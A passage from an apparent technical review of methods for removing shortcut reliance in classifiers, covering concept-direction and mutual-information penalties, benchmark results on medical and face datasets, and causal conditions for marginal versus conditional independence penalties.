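The choice of direction also determines whether the penalty covers copies of the shortcut. In the previous section, a penalty on Z failed because the model could switch to W, a copy of Z with some added noise. Let C, Z and W be three activations. A linear model trained to predict Z puts all its weight on Z, so h is (0, 1, 0) and the penalty fails in the same way. The covariance direction is (0, 1, 1), because W rises one for one with Z. A strong penalty then forces the weights on Z and W to sum to zero. The model can use Z and W only through their difference, which is pure noise, so it learns to predict 0.5C. When the noise in W has variance 0.1, the error after a reversal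 is 0.5, compared with 1.452 for the penalty on Z alone.

Dreyer and colleagues tested each kind of direction in real networks by inserting an artefact into each image and calculating the cosine similarity between h and the resulting change in activations, which is 1 when the two point the same way. For VGG-16, the cosine with the average change was over 0.9 for the covariance direction on all three datasets, and below 0.6 for directions from four kinds of linear model. The cosines were lower for single images, partly because some images barely changed, as when a black timestamp fell on a dark background. Heatmaps that show where in an image a direction responds were a poor substitute for this test, because on these datasets they looked much the same for well-aligned and badly aligned directions.

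Better alignment usually gave a better correction, but not always. Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to a ResNet-18 network that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. On test images that all had timestamps, accuracy was 54% before correction, between 54% and 60% with the four separating directions, and 73% with the covariance direction. When the shortcut was the brightness of hand X-rays, however, accuracy was 67% with the covariance direction and 74% with one of the separating directions. Sticking plasters, which occur naturally in photographs of skin lesions, had little effect on this network even before correction, and accuracy was 79% with or without it.

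### Accuracy after correction

Dreyer and colleagues used four shortcuts in their main experiments. For the task of estimating a child's age group from hand X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images in one group. In ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, they hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images, a change that people can hardly see. The third shortcut was the ImageNet timestamp. The fourth occurs naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where people wearing collars are less often blonde.

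They compared RR-ClArC with the input-gradient loss and with projection, an earlier method that sets the component of every test image's activations along h to the average for images without the attribute. Each cell of the table shows the percentage accuracy on clean images, followed by that on images that all contain the artefact.

| Dataset and network | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | Projection | RR-ClArC |
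|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
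| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
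| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

On images with the artefact, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy in every row, with one tie. Its lead over the input-gradient penalty was 7 to 28 points on the bone-age and ISIC images, where the artefact affects the whole image, so the mask had to cover all of it. On CelebA, where a mask can cover just the collar, the lead was two points or less, within the standard errors.

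Clean accuracy fell by four points or more in three of the twelve rows. Dreyer and colleagues expected some loss, because the direction can overlap with useful features. The loss may be larger on test data that resembles the training data. For the three inserted artefacts, such data would contain the artefact in part of one class, where it helps the uncorrected network. Accuracy on clean images doesn't include that advantage.

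### Penalising the direction or deleting it

In the running example, deleting Z without retraining leaves 0.265C, which has an error of 0.611 at any correlation. Retraining the rest of the model then gives 0.5C, which training with a very strong penalty also approaches. Whenever the layers after the chosen one are linear, an infinitely strong penalty is equivalent to deleting Z and then retraining.

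The two methods differ when the layers are nonlinear. After a projection, the output cannot depend on the component along h, whatever the later layers compute. The penalty only flattens the output around the training examples, so the step function from the previous section could still go unpenalised. But a penalty can be partial or limited to one class, and it lets the later layers adapt.

Projection can also greatly reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 84.2% to 19.7% for EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC. It applies to every image, with or without the attribute, and removes any useful feature that overlaps with h. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to limit this damage by making the directions of correlated concepts perpendicular before deleting one. When a timestamp was inserted into images, the adjusted direction located it more precisely than the original direction did.

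Delzer and Bender (2026) compared the two methods under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and retrained the later layers after each projection. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each combination of label and shortcut that contradicted the correlation. They measured accuracy averaged equally across the four combinations. With correct shortcut labels, the penalty did better than projection in eight of nine tests. The largest gap was 80.5% against 65.6%, on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark as the shortcut.

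When the shortcut labels came from a method that clusters explanation heatmaps, the penalty did worse than projection in three of five tests. In one of them it scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Much of the problem was in choosing among the trained models, since most validation sets had only two images in each rare combination. In another of the three tests, a different model among the twenty best candidates would have done about as well as the one trained with correct labels, so the direction was good enough, but mislabelled validation images led to the wrong choice of model.

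Delzer and Bender also found the penalty very sensitive to its settings, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. Some runs with the penalty needed more than 200 epochs, while projection never needed more than 25. There is no standard range for λ. Delzer and Bender searched from 0.1 to 10 million, while Dreyer and colleagues chose values between 100 million and 500 billion for the bone-age and CelebA networks.

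### What a single direction can miss

A covariance direction only captures a shift in the average activation. Suppose an activation is always 0 without the attribute, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability when the attribute is present. The average is 0 either way, so h has no component along that activation, but later layers can recover the attribute by taking the absolute value.

Attributes made up of many cues may also need more than one direction. When Delzer and Bender used gender as the shortcut for hair colour, the penalty raised average group accuracy only from 72.7% to 74.5% in one version of the data and from 76.2% to 78.6% in another. A method that adds edited images to the training data reached 79.1% and 87.2%, so a larger improvement was possible. Bender helped create that method, and in these tests a classifier trained on balanced data replaced the human expert who checks the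 edits. The small number of examples may also have made h inaccurate.

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) represents shortcuts with a space of several learned directions, shared by all classes, since too few directions may not capture them. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also look for several directions, without using shortcut labels. For each class, they break the activations of image patches down into about ten non-negative concept vectors. They then move the activations of misclassified images one gradient step towards the correct answer, without changing the weights.

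A concept scores high if this step often adds it to images of the class that the network missed and often removes it from images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The reasoning is that a missed water bird still looks like a water bird, so its image probably lacks water.

On Waterbirds, the method picked out about four concepts per network. Deleting them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random gave 43.7%. On CelebA, with gender as the shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The concepts deleted on CelebA were only weakly correlated with gender and seemed to represent the shape and length of the hair. The method needs enough misclassified images, and its results on coloured digits were mixed. Vitry and colleagues only deleted the directions, but a penalty could use them too.

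The choice of layer is another open problem. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout and do not claim it is the best. Delzer and Bender got the best results on simple synthetic images by applying projection just after the first layer. The best layer for hair colour differed between two versions of the same dataset.

A late layer also leaves little to retrain. In ResNet-18, little more than a single linear layer follows the last convolution, so fine-tuning can only reweight features that the network already computes. If the network did not learn a good representation of the core feature during its original training, the penalty cannot create one. The shortcut also remains in the frozen activations, so training a new output layer on them without the penalty may bring the dependence back.

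## Penalising mutual information and other statistical dependence

A penalty on one direction misses any trace of the shortcut elsewhere in the activations. Another approach is to penalise how much can be inferred about the shortcut from the output, regardless of how the shortcut reaches it. This targets statistical dependence instead of sensitivity. This approach requires shortcut labels for the training data, but no masks or directions.

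The usual measure is mutual information. For a model's output f and the shortcut Z, it is

I(f; Z) = E[ln (p(f, z) / (p(f) p(z)))],

where p(f, z) is the joint density, p(f) and p(z) are the separate densities, and the average is over the joint distribution. If f and Z are independent, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the mutual information is zero. Otherwise it is positive. It also equals H(Z) − H(Z | f), the amount by which seeing f reduces the uncertainty (entropy) about Z. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If Z is as unpredictable as a fair coin, H(Z) is 0.69 nats, so no output can carry more than that about it.

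### What the measure catches

A mutual information penalty does penalise the step function that the gradient penalty missed. The function's output completely determines Z, so if the two values of Z are equally common, the mutual information between the output and Z is 0.69 nats, the maximum possible.

A mutual information penalty also penalises dependence on Z through copies of Z. When a very strong gradient penalty on Z moved the shortcut's weight to W, a copy of Z with noise of variance 0.1, the output still had 0.79 nats of mutual information with Z. Changing the units of Z or shrinking the output does not change the mutual information, so the model cannot lower this penalty by scaling its weights down.

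If f and Z are jointly normal with correlation r, the formula simplifies to

I(f; Z) = −½ ln(1 − r²).

For the unpenalised running example, r is 0.933 and the mutual information is 1.02 nats. The model 0.5C, which ignores Z, still has a mutual information of 0.19 nats because C and Z are both correlated with the label.

That remainder matters once the penalty is strong. With λ = 1, minimising the squared error plus λI(f; Z) happens to give exactly 0.5C. With λ = 10, the solution is 0.302C − 0.222Z, which subtracts Z to cancel the association that comes through C. The training error rises from 0.5 to 0.876. As λ grows further, the model approaches 0.265C − 0.212Z, the same limit as for a concept direction computed over the whole population. Measuring the dependence only among examples with the same label would avoid this, but whether the penalty should condition on the label depends on the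 causal structure.

### An adversary that predicts the shortcut

Calculating mutual information requires probability densities, which are unknown for a neural network's output. Mutual information therefore has to be estimated from examples during training, and the estimate has to be differentiable.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, start from the formula H(Z) − H(Z | f). The first term does not depend on the model, so only the second matters. To approximate it, they train a second network, called an adversary, to predict Z. The adversary's average cross-entropy L(Z) can never be lower than H(Z | f), so

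H(Z) − L(Z) ≤ I(f; Z).

The left side gets closer to the true value as the adversary improves. The main network then minimises its label loss minus λL(Z), which favours outputs from which the adversary predicts Z badly.

Kim and colleagues apply the penalty to the features in a late layer instead of to the final prediction. This is stricter, because a prediction computed from the features cannot contain more information about Z than they do. The penalty can also remove information that the prediction would never have used.

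The standard way to train the two networks together comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They wanted features that looked the same for two collections of images, so their Z was the collection that an image came from. If θ stands for the weights that produce the features, φ for the adversary's weights, L(Y) for the label loss and μ for the learning rate, the updates are

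θ ← θ − μ(∂L(Y)/∂θ − λ ∂L(Z)/∂θ)  
φ ← φ − μ ∂L(Z)/∂φ

Only the minus sign before λ is unusual. Ganin and Lempitsky produce it with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the adversary. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so ordinary software can make both updates at once.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

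Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, estimate mutual information with a network T that gives a score to each pair of f and z. Their estimator, MINE, rests on the inequality

I(f; Z) ≥ E[T(f, z)] − ln E′[exp T(f, z)].

E averages over real pairs, and E′ averages over pairs with the values of Z shuffled between examples. Training adjusts T to maximise the right side, which means giving high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. With the best possible T, the right side equals the mutual information. Gradients from small batches are biased because the formula contains the logarithm of an average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over batches.

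Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, use MINE as a penalty against a known shortcut. Their training loop alternates between two networks:

1. The main network computes features for a batch, and the program forms real and shuffled pairs with the shortcut labels.
2. An update to T raises the estimate while the main network stays fixed. The loop repeats these two steps K times, with K = 80 for digits and K = 40 for photographs of faces.
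3. On a new batch, the program computes the label loss plus λ times the estimate.
4. One update to the main network lowers this total, and the loop starts again.

T must be updated repeatedly because every change to the main network changes the features, so the old estimate no longer applies. Ragonesi and colleagues argue that MINE has an advantage over adversarial training here, because T can be trained to convergence at every step, whereas an adversary trained until it is nearly perfect gives almost no useful gradient. They also found that MINE needed large batches and worked best with few features and discrete shortcut labels.

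Ragonesi and colleagues tested the MINE penalty on digits whose colour predicted the label in training but was random in the test data. With the strongest colour cue, accuracy was 47.6% without a penalty, 81.8% with the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues, and 86.4% with MINE. With the weakest cue, the figures were 87.0%, 95.5% and 98.2%. On photographs of faces, where age predicted gender, both methods did about equally well. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest that age and gender are harder to separate than colour and shape.

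Since training should make the mutual information small, an upper bound seems more suitable than a lower one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose

CLUB = E[ln p(z | f)] − E′[ln p(z | f)],

the average log-probability of the true shortcut value given the output, minus the same average for shuffled values. They prove that it is never below I(f; Z) and that the two are equal only when f and Z are independent.

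The proof assumes that p(z | f) is known. It usually isn't, so an auxiliary network q(z | f) has to replace it. The result is still an upper bound if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the distribution of shuffled pairs. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If that condition fails but q is within ε of the true p(z | f), the estimate is off by less than ε. The training loop is the same as for MINE, except that step 2 fits q by maximum likelihood. The simplest version compares each real pair with one random shuffled pair, so the computation grows in proportion to the batch size.

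Even with a perfect q, the bound can be loose. For jointly normal variables it equals r²/(1 − r²), which is 6.72 nats for the unpenalised running example, compared with a true value of 1.02. In simulations with normal variables in twenty dimensions, Cheng and colleagues found that CLUB had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared, while MINE and two other lower bounds mostly fell below the true value. But when the true value was 10 nats, a perfect q would have given about 34, so the low bias is probably partly due to an imperfect q. Looseness alone does little harm in a penalty, because the bound still falls to zero only at independence, but the same λ has a different effect than it does with MINE.

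Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on digits with photographic backgrounds. Accuracy was 59.9% without adaptation, 88.4% with MINE and 94.6% with CLUB, an upper bound on mutual information. Two older upper bounds reached only about 76%, so using an upper bound did not by itself ensure high accuracy.

### Why a low estimate proves little

The adversary's estimate and MINE are both lower bounds, and a lower bound near zero is compatible with any amount of dependence. MINE's estimate is exactly zero if its network T gives every pair the same score. CLUB can also miss dependence if its auxiliary network q is poor. If q ignores f, the two averages in CLUB are equal and the estimate is zero.

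An adversary that can detect some kinds of dependence can still fail in this way. For example, logistic regression cannot detect the dependence between Z and the feature from the previous section, which is always 0 when Z = 0 and is −1 or 1, equally often, when Z = 1. If the two values of Z are equally common, the feature carries 0.69 nats of information about Z, but the adversary can do no better than guess. Its estimate of the mutual information is zero, and the main network receives no gradient from it.

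In practice, adversaries also fail to detect information that they are flexible enough to find. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while an adversary used the network's features to predict the tweeter's race, which the researchers had inferred from dialect. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which suggested that the information was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% with 166,000 new tweets. A likely reason is that the features changed whenever the adversary found a cue, whereas they stayed fixed while the new classifier trained.

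The adversary removed some of the information, since a classifier had reached 64.5% on features trained without an adversary. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once reduced the leak further, but none eliminated it. With λ above 5, the network failed to learn the main task. A fresh classifier trained on frozen features is therefore a better check than the penalty's own value, although it cannot show that all the information is gone.

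An advantage of Ragonesi and colleagues' method is that they can choose λ without unbiased validation data. They take the highest value at which the network still fits the training labels and the estimated mutual information falls. This works only if a fall in the estimate reflects a real fall in dependence.

Estimates are also unreliable when the dependence is strong. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that the variance of MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. It also shows that existing estimators violate basic properties of mutual information, such as the rule that processing a variable cannot add information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to give a high-confidence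 lower bound larger than the order of ln N.

These results matter more when Z is continuous, or when a penalty compares two sets of features, than they do for a binary shortcut, whose mutual information with any variable is at most 0.69 nats.

To avoid fitting a new network for each estimate, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained one network to predict mutual information directly from a dataset. They used 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples. On average, the network needed about half as many samples as the next best estimator to give a reliable result. In principle, such a network could replace the inner loop of the penalty. But the main network might then learn features for which the estimate is too low, and a fixed estimator could not adjust.

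### Measures without a second network

Some measures of dependence can be calculated directly from a batch, with no second network to train. If Z is binary, one can compare the distribution of outputs for Z = 0 with that for Z = 1. If the two are the same, the output carries no information about Z. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) makes this comparison with a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two outputs:

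MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)].

Here u and u′ are independent outputs from the group with Z = 0, and v and v′ are independent outputs from the group with Z = 1. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

With the common Gaussian kernel k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), MMD² is positive for the feature on which the logistic adversary failed, although the two groups have the same mean. All outputs for Z = 0 are the same, so the first term is 1. For Z = 1, two outputs are equal half the time and 2 apart otherwise, so the second term is ½(1 + e⁻²) = 0.568. Outputs from different groups are always 1 apart, so the last term is 2e^(−½) = 1.213. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.568 − 1.213 = 0.355.

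The simplest estimator of MMD² overestimates the difference between groups, especially in small batches. It averages over all pairs in the batch, including each output paired with itself, whose similarity is always 1. When both groups have standard normal outputs, the true MMD² is zero, but the estimate averages 0.085 with ten examples per group. By comparison, a real difference of half a standard deviation between the group means gives an MMD² of only 0.047. With 100 examples per group, the bias falls to 0.008.

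This error also distorts training, because the network can reduce it by making all its outputs alike. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the error on average, but the estimate still varies from batch to batch and can be negative. This variation depends most on the size of the smallest group. In a batch of 50 images where label and shortcut agree 95% of the time, each of the two rare combinations has only one or two images.

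With a fixed kernel, the network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its features. Making the feature in the example ten times smaller lowers MMD² from 0.355 to 0.00007, although the feature still determines Z completely. When the penalty applies to internal features, the next layer can scale them back up.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to shortcuts with many values. It is the squared MMD between the real pairs (f, z) and the shuffled pairs, with a kernel for the outputs multiplied by a kernel for Z. For a batch of n examples, the usual estimate is

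HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K and L are the n × n tables of similarities between outputs and between shortcut values, and H subtracts the mean of each row and column. With suitable kernels, the true value is zero only at independence. If Z is binary and the kernel for Z is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC is the MMD² between the two groups multiplied by 2p²(1 − p)², where p is the share of examples with Z = 1. HSIC therefore gives a much weaker penalty for a rare shortcut: the multiplier is 0.125 when p is one half and 0.016 when it is one tenth.

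Distance correlation replaces similarities with distances. For each pair of examples, it takes the distance between their outputs and the distance between their shortcut values, and centres both tables in the same way. The distance covariance is the square root of the average product of matching entries in the two centred tables. The distance correlation is this value divided by the square root of the product of each variable's distance covariance with itself. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the variables are independent. For the feature in the example, it is 0.67, while the ordinary correlation is 0. Shrinking the feature does not change the distance correlation, because the numerator and denominator shrink together.

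### How the penalties compare

The broadest comparison comes from Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used three tasks, each with a binary label and a binary shortcut that agreed in 95% of the training images:

- distinguishing the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick strokes as the shortcut
- detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
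- detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, with an artificial noise filter as the shortcut

For most methods, the network produced two features to predict the label and two to predict the shortcut, and the penalty reduced the dependence between the two pairs. The adversarial method used a single set of features. Müller and Berens also tried rebalancing, alone and with each penalty, by showing the network rare combinations of label and shortcut more often during training.

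They tested every model on the original test images, on a balanced set where label and shortcut were unrelated, and on an inverted set where their correlation was reversed. The table gives AUROC (in %) on the inverted sets. The last two columns are for the chest X-rays. The first gives a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting the patient's sex from the features meant for the diagnosis (50% is chance), and the second gives the training time in minutes.

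| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Accuracy for sex | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85 | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67 | 2 |
| Adversary | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69 | 19 |
| Adversary + rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 | 61 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76 | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54 | 3 |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52 | 52 |
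| MINE + rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 | 50 | 23 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82 | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 | 60 | 1 |

On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did as well as the best penalties, within a standard deviation of three to five points. The penalties helped more on the eye scans, where rebalancing alone reached 90 with a standard deviation of 9, and distance correlation with rebalancing reached 98 with almost no variation. MINE was the only penalty that did equally well without rebalancing, but on the digits it took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for ordinary training and three for distance correlation with rebalancing.

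Rebalancing left much more information about sex in the features than MINE did, yet the two methods had almost the same AUROC. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. Removing every trace of the shortcut may be unnecessary if the only goal is accurate prediction after a shift.

Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because its penalty otherwise conflicts with accurate prediction. When two balanced binary labels agree 95% of the time, they share 0.49 nats of information. Features that predict both labels perfectly must share at least as much, so the penalty can reach zero only if the predictions get worse. Rebalancing removes the conflict by removing the correlation between the labels. The same conflict applies to MINE without rebalancing, and it is unclear why MINE did so well, though it trained for far longer (132 epochs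 on the chest X-rays, compared with 19 for distance correlation).

The poor results for MMD may be only weak evidence against MMD as a measure of dependence on Z. Müller and Berens's penalty compared the distribution of the label features with the distribution of the shortcut features, rather than comparing the outputs for the two values of the shortcut. Features can have equal distributions and still be dependent, so this penalty would be zero even if the label features were an exact copy of the shortcut features. Something like this may have happened on the digits, where a classifier could predict stroke thickness from the label features with 98% accuracy after MMD with rebalancing, compared with 80% without any penalty. Müller and Berens suggest another explanation, that kernel measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed.

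The benefit also depended on how strongly the shortcut correlated with the label. On the digits, no method clearly beat ordinary training until the two agreed more than 85% of the time. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70%.

None of the test sets repeats the correlation in the training data, so the benchmark does not measure how much the penalty reduces in-distribution accuracy. Ragonesi and colleagues give a small example of this reduction. They predicted the credit risk of 1,000 bank customers, with age as the attribute to remove, and tested on a random 30% of the same data. With λ = 0.5, accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. With λ = 1, it was 72%, with a standard deviation of three points, compared with 73% or 74% for four earlier methods. True-positive rates for younger and older customers differed by five percentage points, as little as for the best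 of those methods.

### Newer methods with shortcut labels

Recent work often combines an information penalty with other remedies, which makes it hard to tell what the penalty contributes. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud et al., 2026) reports an experiment that separates their effects. The method keeps the weights of an ordinarily trained network fixed and learns which neurons to remove. Its loss combines a cross-entropy term that gives more weight to rare combinations of label and shortcut with a penalty on the mutual information between the shortcut and an auxiliary classifier's prediction of it.

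One experiment tested reweighting and the penalty, separately and together, on digits whose background colour matched the label in 99% of training images. On test images without this correlation, accuracy was 91.9% with neither, 91.1% with the penalty alone, 96.0% with reweighting alone and 96.1% with both. Reweighting therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain. The penalty mainly made the network smaller. Used alone, it raised the share of parameters removed from 5.8% to 18.7%.

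On toxic-comment detection, where mentions of sensitive groups were the shortcut, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4%. This required a validation set to choose the best version of the network. Without one, worst-group accuracy was 67.9%.

Suppressing one shortcut can also increase a model's reliance on others. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) address several known shortcuts at once. They train a separate encoder to predict each shortcut, and add the encoders' features to those of the main network while it learns the task. They then drop these additions and fine-tune the main network with a gradient penalty. For each image and shortcut, they remove the part of the encoder's feature vector parallel to the main network's features, and penalise the squared gradient of the label loss along what remains.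 The penalised direction therefore differs from image to image, unlike the single concept direction of Dreyer and colleagues.

Dwivedi and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved by up to 8% on photographs and synthetic digits, and that the amplification of the training data's biases fell by half. Their claim that the penalty makes the network provably invariant to all the known shortcuts is too strong. The penalty has a small fixed weight of 0.01 and acts only on gradients at the training images, so, like other gradient penalties, it can miss cases where the output is flat at those images but changes between them. The layers that produce the features also keep training, so the penalised directions may go out of date.

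## How the causal structure decides which dependence to penalise

A penalty on statistical dependence can encourage marginal independence, by comparing a model's outputs across the values of Z over the whole population, or conditional independence, by comparing them only among examples that share a label. In the running example, only a conditional penalty leads to the model that ignores the shortcut, but on other data only a marginal one does. Veitch and colleagues show that the choice depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, and on how the label and the shortcut came to be correlated.

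### Two causal graphs

In their causal example, a classifier reads a product review and predicts whether shoppers will vote it helpful. Shoppers read the text and then vote, so the input causes the label. The shortcut is the review's sentiment. In the anti-causal example, a classifier predicts a film's star rating from a review. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the input. The shortcut is the film's genre, and a model that changes its prediction when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant" is responding to it.

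In both cases they divide the input into three parts according to what affects what:

- Z does not affect the core part (C in the running example).
- Z affects the shortcut part, which has no causal link to the label.
- Z affects the mixed part, which also has a causal link to the label.

These parts need not be separate words or pixels, and nobody has to identify them. They matter because a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the core part. In the table, an arrow runs from cause to effect, and a double arrow marks an association with no causal effect in either direction.

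| | Causal direction | Anti-causal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Core part | core → Y | Y → core |
| Shortcut part | Z → shortcut part | Z → shortcut part |
| Mixed part | Z → mixed → Y | Z → mixed ← Y |
| Non-causal link | Y ↔ Z | Y ↔ Z |

The non-causal link can arise in two ways. Under confounding, Y and Z have a common cause. If people write more positive reviews of books, and book buyers are also more likely to vote a review helpful, then product type links sentiment to helpfulness. Under selection, the chance that an example enters the dataset depends on both Y and Z. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then be correlated with high ratings in the dataset, even if it isn't among all films. Makar and colleagues also introduced selection when they removed most of the healthy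 women from their chest X-ray data.

Veitch and colleagues call the association purely spurious if, once the core part and Z are known, the rest of the input, including the mixed part, gives no further information about the label.

### From the graph to the penalty

Their main theorem lists what every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy:

| How the data arose | Condition |
|---|---|
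| Anti-causal | Conditional independence |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | Marginal independence |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | Conditional independence |

The proof depends on the paths between the core part and Z. An invariant predictor is a function of the core part, so if the core part is independent of Z, the predictor is too. A path carries association unless a variable on it blocks it. A common cause, or a variable in the middle of a causal chain, blocks the path once its value is fixed, whereas a common effect blocks the path until its value is fixed. For example, fire and burglary may be unrelated, but if an alarm responds to both and is ringing, ruling out fire makes burglary more likely.

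In the anti-causal graph, the path core ← Y ↔ Z is open over the whole population, so even a perfect predictor is associated with Z. Fixing Y closes this path. The other path, core ← Y → mixed ← Z, is closed even before Y is fixed, because the mixed part is a common effect of Y and Z.

With confounding in the causal direction, the path is core → Y ← U → Z, where U is the hidden common cause. Y is a common effect of the core part and U, so the core part and Z are independent over the whole population, but fixing Y creates an association between them. For example, among reviews that shoppers found helpful, those with poor content are more likely to be about books, and therefore more likely to be positive.

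With selection in the causal direction, the path is core → Y → S ← Z, where S records whether an example entered the dataset. Every example in the data was selected, so S is fixed and the path is open. Fixing Y closes this path but opens core → Y ← mixed ← Z, so the theorem requires a purely spurious association. If causal-direction data involve both confounding and selection, the theorem guarantees neither condition.

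Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1 as the marginal penalty. For the conditional penalty, they calculate the MMD separately for each label and add the two results. Other measures of dependence would also work.

Fairness researchers call the marginal condition demographic parity and the conditional one equalised odds, and they usually choose between them on ethical grounds. The theorem gives a causal reason for the choice if the aim is counterfactual invariance.

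Fawkes and Evans extend the theorem to other graphs. In their version, an invariant predictor must be independent of Z given any set of variables that meets two conditions. The set must block every non-causal path between Z and the prediction, and it must not contain any variable on a causal path between them or any descendant of such a variable. In the anti-causal graph, the label alone meets both conditions.

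### Both penalties in numbers

The running example is anti-causal, because C is the label plus noise. For the model aC + bZ, marginal independence requires b = −0.8a, and the best such model is again 0.265C − 0.212Z. Among examples with the same label, the covariance between the output and Z is 0.36b, so conditional independence requires b = 0, and the best model is then 0.5C.

Changing the causal structure reverses the result. Let C be a standard normal cause of the label, independent of Z, and let

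Y = 0.5C + the effect of a hidden common cause + noise,

where the common cause also affects Z. Choose the effect and the noise so that Y has variance 1 and, as before, a correlation of 0.8 with Z. Marginal independence now requires b = 0. Conditional independence requires 0.36b = 0.4a, because C and Z both go with higher values of Y, so among examples with the same label a high C goes with a low Z. The model has to add Z to cancel this association.

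| Data | Penalty | a | b | Error in training | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | None | 0.265 | 0.588 | 0.265 | 1.649 |
| Anti-causal | Marginal | 0.265 | −0.212 | 0.905 | 0.406 |
| Anti-causal | Conditional | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, confounded | None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 2.67 |
| Causal, confounded | Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Causal, confounded | Conditional | 0.622 | 0.691 | 0.137 | 2.347 |

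On the anti-causal data, the model trained with the marginal penalty does well after a reversal only because its negative weight on Z then has the right sign. The marginal penalty favours this model because it also penalises the correct model, 0.5C, whose association with Z comes entirely through the label. On the confounded data, the conditional penalty barely reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut, however strong the penalty is.

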